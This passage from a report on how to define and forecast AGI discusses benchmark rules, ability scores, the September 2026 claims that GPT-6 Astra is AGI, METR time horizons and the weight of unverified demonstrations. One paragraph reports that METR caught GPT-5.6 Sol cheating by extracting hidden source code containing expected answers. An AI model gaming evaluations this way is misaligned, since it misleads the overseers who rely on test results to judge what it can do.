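| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system can perform some tasks at a higher level than its overall rating. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and similar systems as "Emerging" because they were competent at short essays and simple programs but not at most other tasks. They thought level 2 came closest to what many people had meant by AGI.

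This rule doesn't set the share of tasks a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect that share to be very high but probably not 100%, because people don't perform consistently across all tasks either, and we still consider them generally intelligent. In the same discussion, they write that a system that passes the majority of a future benchmark would have the matching level of generality for practical purposes. They also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI. A system that passed 70% of the tasks would be an AGI by the majority standard but not by the other two.

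Morris and colleagues call the right proportion of tasks an open research question, and they want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. That suits researchers who follow progress from year to year, but someone writing a forecasting question about 2050 needs to specify the list of tasks and the required percentage at the outset.

They also ask whether some tasks should be compulsory. Such a requirement could improve on all four rules. A definition could require human-level performance on 90% of tasks and a lower minimum on the rest. If that minimum were a quarter of human speed, the machine that finishes the job in 5 hours would pass and the one that never finishes would fail. In terms of the levels, a system might have to be Competent at nearly all tasks and at least Emerging at every one.

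### A score for ten abilities

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and more than thirty coauthors took a different approach. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which cognitive test scores tend to go together in people. Each of ten abilities counts for 10% of the total, and physical skills don't count. These are the scores they gave two OpenAI models:

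| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
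| Total | 27% | 57% |

Developers have released much stronger models since, so the totals are weak evidence about AI at the end of 2026. The method is still a useful example of a weighted average.

As a definition of AGI, though, it is stricter than an average. A system counts as AGI only at 100%, which requires full marks for all ten abilities. The average measures progress, but a total of 90% or 95% can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and zero for storing long-term memories, which would leave it with a form of "amnesia". They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

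Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. Speed counts as much as reasoning, for example, but someone interested in scientific research might want reasoning to count for more. Different weights would change how close a system seems to 100%, but not when it gets there.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strength in one ability make up for a total lack of another. He proposes a family of averages instead. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the overall score is

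((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p gets smaller, low scores pull the result down more. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the weakest score as p goes to negative infinity. Someone who prefers a compromise between the average rule and the weakest-ability rule can therefore choose a value of p below 1.

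Using slightly different figures from the ones above, Fourati calculates that GPT-5 scores 58% on the ordinary average, 16% on the geometric mean and 0% on the harmonic mean. His preferred measure, which averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, gives 24%.

The 16% and the 24% are less reliable than they seem. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces the zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on which number he picks. If he had used 0.1%, the geometric mean would have been about 31%. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning problems. Fourati points out that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%, but that is weak evidence for his formula.

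He is still right that an average overstates what an uneven system can do if its abilities depend on one another. How much it overstates is a factual question, so it can't be settled by choosing a value of p. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30% would add three percentage points to the ordinary average but lift the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. To find out which is more accurate, one would have to measure how much more useful a model becomes when it can remember.

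A review of rival definitions, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), credits the ten-ability score with fixing its list in advance, so that nobody can make a system qualify by picking the abilities it happens to have. The review also finds that the definition does not specify whether a system qualifies if it can do everything on the list when prompted but never starts a task itself.

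### Does general intelligence require universal mastery?

In early 2026, *Nature* published a commentary by philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

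Erika Johnson sets out the argument in an article for the University of California. People have general intelligence, but no one knows everything, avoids all mistakes or can do every cognitive task, so general intelligence can't require perfection or universal mastery. It requires breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those areas. Chen and his coauthors think language models have both.

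They judge this by the sort of evidence people use for one another, in three tiers:

- The first is what a Turing test demands, such as basic literacy and adequate conversation.

- The second is expert performance, including gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields.

- The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans ever achieve.

They thought leading models had reached the first two tiers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis about nine months later is a good candidate for the third, although a mathematician worked on it with Claude.

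In the commentary, Chen and his coauthors also answer several objections. They respond to the complaint that models invent facts by pointing out that people have false memories and still do valuable work. They don't count the lack of a body against models, because the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and nobody doubted his intelligence. They also think companies confuse the matter by demanding perfect reliability or instant learning, which nobody demands of an individual person.

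The argument works well against requiring competence at every task, but it is less convincing as a defense of any gap a model has. Most people can't translate Japanese or prove theorems because they never learned to, and many of them could learn. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storing memories. This gap is different, because a system that retains nothing new can't fill its other gaps through experience. A person with severe amnesia is still intelligent, as Chen and his coauthors could reply, but would struggle to keep most jobs. So a system might have general intelligence and still be unable to replace many workers.

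Other critics doubt that performance shows intelligence at all. A letter in *Nature* is titled *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) objects that a big enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every question, could do all the same tasks, and few people would call a table intelligent.

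This matters a great deal in the philosophy of mind but much less in forecasting. A lookup table that did everything would fulfil a forecast about what machines can do. Nobody could build such a table, though, and a smaller one would fail on questions its builders had not foreseen. Forecasters can test for that weakness with new problems. For example, a system that produced a proof mathematicians had sought since 1859 could not have copied it.

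The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) raises an objection that is more useful to forecasters. It criticizes the commentary for slipping from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence", and argues that the bigger problem is the question the commentary sets out to answer. "AGI" has acquired meanings that "general intelligence" lacks, including OpenAI's "most economically valuable work". Someone could accept everything Chen and his coauthors say about intelligence and still answer "no" to a question about AGI. The same ambiguity affects the dispute over whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

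The usual vocabulary may make human-level AI harder to define. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticizes the familiar scale from narrow AI to general, roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but can also miscount coffee mugs doesn't fit well anywhere on that scale.

### How the choice of comparison human changes the verdict

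"Humans" in "better than humans" can mean almost anyone. Suppose a system does ten kinds of work. It is better than 95% of the professionals in seven of them, better than 60% in two, and better than only 20% in the last. People without training are worse than the system at all ten. Its abilities are the same in every row of this table:

| Comparison human | Tasks where the system is better | Better at 90%? | Better at all? |
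|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained adult | 10 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Median professional in each task | 9 of 10 | Yes | No |
| 90th-percentile professional in each task | 7 of 10 | No | No |
| Best person at each task | 0 of 10 | No | No |

The choice of human changes the answer here as much as the choice of rule does.

The last three rows also compare one system with ten different specialists. Morris and colleagues make a similar comparison, because they measure performance on each task only against adults who have the relevant skill. By that standard, hardly anyone would reach their "Competent" level across most cognitive tasks.

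Hendrycks and colleagues intend to compare AI with one "well-educated adult", not with the combined knowledge of many. But a score of 100% represents someone who is "highly proficient" in all ten abilities, which cover calculus, musical judgment and reaction time as well as history. Most people with a college degree would fall short, so the standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests.

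On Humanity's First Exam, the best models beat a single human rater, but a majority vote of the four raters for each question would have got every question right. That is only because Kelly and colleagues had removed questions that fewer than three raters solved. Before that cut, at least three of the four raters were right on 80% of questions, about as often as a single rater was.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that comparing AI with an individual misses something essential about human intelligence. The comparison also has a practical problem, because most work depends on being able to ask a colleague, look something up or use a calculator. Morris and colleagues think the rules on such tools may have to vary with the task, and they give the example of self-driving cars. Anyone deciding whether a self-driving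 car is safe enough should compare it with a person driving a car with modern safety features, since that is the driver it would replace.

### Weaknesses that other work depends on

Counting tasks treats each failure as separate. In the ten-task job, a person could take over the tenth task without changing the other nine, but not if the tenth "task" were remembering what happened during the first nine.

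Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, and they consider storing new memories perhaps the most important weak part in AI. Developers work around it by giving a model a very long text to read at the start of each session, which might include all of a company's code. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is expensive and fails on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Models now complete much longer tasks than they did in 2025, so the workaround has been more effective than the low score might have suggested. It is still unclear whether it can work for a job that lasts years.

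A definition should specify whether such workarounds count. For most purposes they should, because an employer cares whether the system remembers a client, not how it does so. They are less acceptable if a person has to prepare the text each time, because the system is then not working unaided.

Poor vision also affects much other work, such as reading charts, using software through a screen and operating a robot. Longer reasoning does not seem to help much. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, its consistency fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on images. This suggests that better vision will have to come from better perception rather than longer reasoning, and that it may not arrive along with better mathematics.

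AI research is an example of uneven ability within a single occupation. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its AI agents, which succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. An average of these figures would be a poor guide to how much faster research can go. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress will probably be slower than measurements of its agents suggest. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, so a system that did everything else would have to wait for their decisions.

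Inconsistency matters most where mistakes are hard to catch. Claude could make many errors and still prove the Riemann hypothesis, because proof-checking programs would reject a faulty step and it could try again. But when a model misreads the dose on a photographed prescription, there may be no similar check to catch the error. If someone has to recheck every prescription, the model saves much less work, even if it is right 98% of the time.

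## The claims of September 2026 that AGI had arrived

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was reasonable to feel that the "AGI era" had begun. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted, "AGI has arrived." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after the release, notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

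Their critics were looking at the same model and mostly the same published scores, so the dispute is useful for seeing how much a verdict on AGI depends on the definition.

### What OpenAI announced and what Brockman said

In its official announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned" and listed several dozen benchmark scores, but did not call it AGI. Brockman made the remarks about an AGI era to journalists.

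His longest statement is in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which he recorded before the release. He said that "in some ways" we are "into the AGI era now", and that OpenAI had once expected a point that everyone would recognize as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He also said that one of three models (the previous one, Astra or the next one) would "cross most people's AGI threshold", which is mainly a prediction about what people will call AGI.

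Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying at the press briefing that when people look back and ask when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model". According to Huxiu, a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration of AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer had anything to do with OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which had dropped its AGI clause in April, and was now more of a concept about the company's mission or spirit.

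AGI Society attributes a stronger statement to him, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and links to the Stratechery interview. The quotation does not appear in the part of the interview that discusses the AGI era, though he may have said it elsewhere. It would clearly resolve the question "Will OpenAI's president say by the end of 2026 that AGI exists?" as yes, while people could dispute whether the other quotations do.

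His colleagues gave different answers at about the same time. Huxiu reports that about a week earlier Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told *Time* that OpenAI had not quite reached AGI, but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had come 80% of the way. Altman has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

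### Huang's post and the replies

Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and sells the chips that train such models, so Huang had an interest in the claim. He offered no argument for it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, replied within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his objection that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

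Marcus helped develop the ten-ability AGI score that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, but he answered Huang with a different standard, a list of ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, complains that several of those tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to OpenAI's definitions. She said that "most economically valuable work" depends on what a society chooses to pay for, and that "generally smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with which tools.

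In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed three other researchers who already had settled ideas of what AGI means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, years before Astra, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term AGI, had been using Astra and found that it worked faster than he did, but that it did nothing he couldn't do himself and lacked a creative spark.

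Forrester concluded that AGI had arrived, using criteria it had set in August 2025. It had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools, and it expected a first stage, "competent" AGI, between 2026 and 2030. When it scored Astra a year later, it found that tool-building was clearly present, self-learning was present within a single session, and collaboration was weak.

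Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria before scoring Astra against them, which hardly anyone else in the debate did. But it wrote the criteria, chose the evidence and gave the verdict itself. It concludes that Astra meets its definition, though it describes Astra as just over the threshold on two of the three criteria. Its first stage of AGI requires only that a system work well in a specific domain under close supervision, whereas HLMI requires unaided machines to beat human workers at every task. A reader who saw only the headline "AGI has arrived" could easily confuse the two.

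### Astra and the proposed tests

AGI Society states that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", so it checks Astra against many of the tests researchers have proposed since 1950. For the first two tests in the table below, it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. The other entries are based on what OpenAI and the benchmark's own testers published.

| Test | What the machine must do | Evidence on Astra in September 2026 |
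|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Converse like a person | Results from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't account for through its design | Results from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 99.9% in one setup, 62.7% in another |
| Marcus-Brundage tasks | Complete at least eight of ten very different tasks | No result in OpenAI's announcement |
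| Employment Test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | Scores on samples of office and computer work only |
| Robot Student Test | Attend a university and earn a degree | No result in OpenAI's announcement |
| Coffee Test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | No result in OpenAI's announcement; needs a robot body |

Astra had not taken most of these tests, so by these standards the claim that AGI had arrived was neither confirmed nor refuted. Some of the tests would be expensive to run, and the Coffee Test requires hardware that does not come with a language model.

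The evidence from earlier models is reasonable, since a newer model can probably converse at least as well, but it would not satisfy a question like the ones on Metaculus, which require a single system to pass every test. AGI Society makes a related point about mathematics. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. This division of work matters for a claim that Astra is AGI, but not for HLMI, which lets machines qualify as a group.

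Astra's scores on samples of work come closest to testing OpenAI's charter definition of AGI, which requires outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". Astra completed 41.4% of AutomationBench, a set of professional tasks, up from 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of a computer through its screen. OpenAI published no human scores beside these, so they don't show whether Astra outperforms people at this work, let alone at most work.

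Benchmark scores also make it hard to see why AGI should have begun with Astra. Brockman particularly emphasized computer use, but in OpenAI's own table Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% on OSWorld, only 2.4 points less than Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beat Astra by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164 on Epoch AI's overall index, and gives Astra 164 and Fable 5.1 167 for software engineering. If Astra's general ability makes it AGI, Fable 5.1 is presumably AGI too.

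### One benchmark and two scores

The most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a player into a simple turn-based game and doesn't explain the rules or the goal. People can solve all of the games. Forrester recalls that leading AI models had been scoring about 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two sets of results:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup that keeps reasoning |
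|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A model plays by answering a series of requests, each for its next move. In the standard setup, only the notes it writes carry over from one request to the next. The second setup uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. With this setup, Astra finished faster and used about half as many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) on the games it solved in both setups.

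Preserving Astra's reasoning made much more difference than raising its effort setting. Astra did better at the lowest setting with its reasoning preserved than at the highest setting without it. The standard scores therefore seem to depend more on how well Astra takes notes than on whether it can figure out a game.

Which score should count depends on the purpose. The people ARC Prize tested could remember what they had worked out a few moves earlier, so the second setup is closer to the conditions for humans, and also to what customers get. The standard setup is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too. It now publishes both scores with labels. Someone writing a forecasting question about whether a model would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would probably not have thought to specify what the model may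 remember, and without that detail the question would have no clear answer for Astra.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores came from heavy optimization of prompts. On ARC-AGI-3, the documented difference between Astra's setup and the standard one is in memory, and OpenAI says the two settings it changed do not target the benchmark. But OpenAI's announcement gives only the 99.9% score for Astra, next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and its footnote mentions the changed settings only for Astra. If the other two models ran in the standard setup, the fair comparison with Opus 5 is 62.7% to 30.2%, which is still a large lead.

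ARC Prize also compared Astra's move counts with a human baseline, the median number of moves on each level in tests of about 500 members of the public. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure, so the result is evidence of fast learning.

It still did not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people learn.

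### How long a task Astra can complete

Huxiu's article also reports that Astra's working time falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%.

These numbers are in the form that METR uses for its time horizons. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a human expert needs for the task. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those values. If the curve depends on the logarithm of task length, it has the form

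p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons of 12 hours and 70 minutes give b ≈ 0.59. On the same curve, the horizon would be about 18 minutes at 90% success and 5 minutes at 95%. One model could therefore count as able to do more than a full day's work, or only a few minutes of it, depending on a percentage that many definitions leave out.

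But METR's published measurements do not confirm these numbers for Astra. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and Huxiu's article appeared one week after the release, so METR would have needed early access to finish by then. The 12-hour figure matches METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra cited in March. Huxiu probably attributed an older model's result to Astra.

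It also treats the horizon as the time a model can work alone. METR warns against this reading because the horizon measures how long tasks take humans, and AI agents are usually several times faster when they succeed.

The figure for Astra that does trace back to METR, about a work week, comes from its November update. Faisal reports that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Before that update, METR had considered anything above 16 hours unreliable.

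When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it found that the horizon also depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

Astra also has a much shorter time horizon when it can't write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts this horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes at a 50% success rate, based on a set of tasks that Astra has nearly exhausted.

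The largest gap is between benchmarks and ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because he extrapolated the benchmark horizons from Epoch's index, so METR did not measure them, and because some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even if the ratios are several times too high, a benchmark horizon of a week would be a poor guide to what Astra can be trusted to finish in an office.

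### Disagreements about facts and about the word

Some critics made testable claims, of which Walsh's is the clearest. The test of easy questions that Google researchers published in November suggests that his claim holds, since even the best models still miscounted objects in pictures, although nobody gave the questions to eight-year-olds.

Goertzel's claim that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself is harder to defend if it is extended to people in general. OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, down from the previous best of 240. It also improved a bound on large gaps between primes that nobody had improved in that respect for more than 80 years, though mathematicians had been trying.

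The evidence for a weakness in judgment is better. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's November tests. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a definition of AGI includes the judgment needed to run a research project, these results are direct evidence that current models do not meet it.

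Bach and Agüera y Arcas have a different kind of disagreement, which no further test of Astra would settle. Nobody disputes that Astra was trained on far more text than a person could read, but Bach thinks this disqualifies it as AGI and Agüera y Arcas does not. Forrester and Marcus could likewise accept every score in OpenAI's table and still give opposite verdicts.

Johnson concludes from the lack of a stable definition that Astra has not achieved AGI. But without a definition, "no" is as hard to justify as "yes", so her reason better supports saying that the question has no answer yet. Huxiu argues that the dispute would have disappeared if a model had really crossed the threshold. But much of the dispute would continue even if everyone agreed about what Astra can do.

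### What the claims settled

The claims settled none of the main forecasting questions. Both Metaculus questions about general AI were still open weeks later. A developer's statement can count as evidence for the harder one, but Brockman, in his remarks about an era, did not say that a system had passed any of that question's four tests. Astra may be one reason forecasters predicted an earlier date for general AI in October than in June, though they also had several other releases to consider.

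The Marcus-Brundage bet concerns the state of AI at the end of 2027. Altman forecast that by December 31, 2026, there would be an internal system he would call AGI, but outsiders can't see the system, and only he can say what he would call it.

A much narrower forecast can be checked because it was about a measurement. The researchers who estimated Astra's horizon without written reasoning had earlier given a median forecast that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The bottom of their range for Astra is 8 minutes, so AI probably passed that mark more than a year early.

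OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Better models can change only the verdicts that depend on ability. Walsh could accept that AGI has arrived if people stopped finding simple tasks that models fail. Goertzel might too after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, which is hard to describe as mere speed. The evidence on ordinary jobs counts against the claim, since neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Fable 5.2 met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. Agüera y Arcas and Forrester had already said that AGI had arrived, and Johnson's objection would apply to any model until people agree on a definition.

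## Demonstrations that nobody outside has tested

Outsiders could try GPT-6 Astra, but when a developer announces a system it has not released, forecasters have to decide how much the announcement proves. They also have to decide which day the event happened, because months can pass between when a system first works and when anyone else confirms it.

### From possible to on sale

A forecast can count a capability at any of several stages:

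| Stage | What has happened | A rule that uses this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Someone could build the system | The HLMI surveys |
| Built | The system exists, perhaps in secret | The olympiad bet described below |
| Announced | The developer says what it can do | Metaculus' general AI question |
| Shown | The developer demonstrates it | Metaculus' general AI question |
| Tested | Outsiders try it under conditions they control | The Kurzweil-Kapor wager |
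| On sale | Customers can use it | LEAP's AGI question |

AI Impacts told researchers forecasting HLMI to "think feasibility, not adoption", while the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI for LEAP requires it to be "commercially available". The HLMI date should therefore come before the AGI date, even if both definitions required the same abilities.

Metaculus' question about general AI resolves on a demonstration, a developer's statement or a committee's vote, whichever comes first. According to the copy of the rules on Manifold, the statement must be "confident" and "credible". The rules do not require an outsider to watch the demonstration.

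A single success is also enough for two of the four criteria, the Turing test and the model car, even though the Turing test criterion asks for a system that can "reliably" pass. A system that passes only a quarter of such tests has a 90% chance of passing at least once in eight attempts, and its developer could announce only that success. The programming criterion is stricter because it counts only the first attempt at each problem.

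### What one demonstration proves

A demonstration should change a forecaster's mind less if systems without the ability would often pass it too. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

Suppose that 5% of claims of a certain kind are true. Developers demonstrate their systems, and 90% of the real ones pass, but so do 20% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are true and 45 of those pass. The other 950 are false and 190 of those pass. The chance that a claim is true, given that the system passed, is therefore

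45 / (45 + 190) ≈ 19%

If a stricter demonstration let through only 1% of false claims, about 9.5 would pass instead of 190, and the chance that a claim that passed was true would be 45 / 54.5, or about 83%.

Making the demonstration easier for systems that have the ability helps much less. If all of them passed instead of 90%, the 19% would rise only to 21%. Test designers should therefore worry mostly about how a system without the ability could pass.

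The starting probability also matters. If the forecaster had initially thought the claim was 50% likely, the weaker demonstration would have raised that to 82%. So two people who start with different probabilities can agree about how good a demonstration was and still reasonably disagree about whether to believe the claim.

Repetition helps if the demonstrations are independent. Three successes in a row on the weaker demonstration raise a probability of 5% to about 83%, as much as a single success on the stricter demonstration does. But if a hidden operator was responsible for the first success, two more successes with the same operator add no evidence.

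Hidden failures make a published success weaker evidence. Suppose a developer makes ten attempts in private and publishes a success if it gets one. A system without the claimed ability that has a 20% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once 89% of the time, and a system with the ability almost always will. If a forecaster initially gives a 5% probability that the system has the ability, the published success should raise it to less than 6%. A rule that accepts a single demonstration needs to specify how many attempts the developer may make, or at least require the developer to report them all.

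### Eugene Goostman

On June 8, 2014, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first computer program to pass the Turing test. The chatbot claimed to be a 13-year-old boy who spoke English as a second language. Kevin Warwick, a professor at the university, said that the event had included more simultaneous comparisons than any earlier one, that it had been independently verified, and that the judges could talk about anything.

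People began congratulating Ray Kurzweil on winning his bet with Mitchell Kapor, which was worth $20,000 to the winner's chosen charity. Kurzweil told them it was too early. He thought the chatbot's invented identity was in effect a restriction, because judges would excuse mistakes and odd answers from a foreign child. The conversations had reportedly lasted only five minutes each, and he considered it easy to fool inexperienced judges in that time. (The wager gives each judge two hours per candidate.)

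He also tried the program himself. When he asked how many marbles he would have if he started with two and added two more, it replied that it had forgotten the number.

Kurzweil's verdict is unusually credible because he stood to gain from the opposite one. The case also shows that judges alone don't make a test informative, because many systems that fall short of human-level AI could pass a five-minute chat by playing a character who has an excuse for every error.

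Kurzweil had predicted premature announcements of this sort in an earlier book. He expected knowledgeable observers to debunk them, and he thought a machine would cross the real threshold long before there was broad agreement that it had. If he is right, a rule that requires broad agreement will usually give too late a date.

### Who is controlling the robot

A robot demonstration can be real and still mislead. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots served drinks and talked with guests while people partly controlled them remotely. Serving the drinks is evidence of what the robots' hands and joints can do, but it is little evidence that software could have done the job unaided, since a robot with a remote operator would look much the same as one without.

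Viewers often can't tell whether a person is steering the robot in a video. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten promotional videos from robot makers on October 28. Three, all from Figure, were labeled as autonomous. One was partly labeled, five had no label, and the site could not check the last. None had a label showing when a person was steering. The sample is small and the site is little known. A missing label doesn't mean that a person was steering, but it leaves viewers unable to settle the question from the video alone.

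Metaculus requires the robot that builds the model car to work "autonomously", so a remotely operated one would not qualify. But an administrator who saw only an edited video might not be able to tell whether someone was operating the robot remotely. An observer in the room could cut the robot's outside connection and give it a different kit.

### The olympiad golds of 2025

In the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students attempt six problems, each worth seven points, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, on which only six of the 630 students got full marks.

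OpenAI had three former medalists grade its model's answers. In its announcement, which Willison reproduces, OpenAI described the model as experimental and said it did not plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) of Google DeepMind reported that olympiad coordinators had graded their model's answers by the same criteria as students' answers. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score.

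OpenAI announced its result on Saturday, July 19, and Google DeepMind on Monday, July 21. Willison (2025) quotes both companies on the timing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because the olympiad's board wanted independent experts to verify results first and the students to get their share of attention. Noam Brown of OpenAI said a board member had asked his company only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did. A question with a deadline of July 20 would have counted OpenAI's result but not Google DeepMind's, because the two companies had understood a request about publicity differently.

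A rule requiring "official" grading might also have caused an argument. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by a volunteer grader, describes claims of official grading as "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few coordinators is not the same as going through the contest's full procedure. It calls for someone outside the AI companies to set and publish the conditions of such tests.

Nobody now doubts that the answers were correct. The grading did not cover how the models had produced them, as Luong and Lockhart acknowledge. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes Dolinar as saying that the organization could not check how much computing the companies had used, whether people had been involved, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* notes that both companies posted their solutions but asks whether they also posted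 their exact prompts, because a small hint in a prompt can make a problem much easier.

Google DeepMind disclosed some of its preparation. It had given its model a collection of high-quality solutions to other mathematics problems and general tips on approaching olympiad questions. That seems fair, since students prepare in much the same way, but the writer of a forecasting question might want to allow or forbid it explicitly.

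### How two forecasters settled their bet

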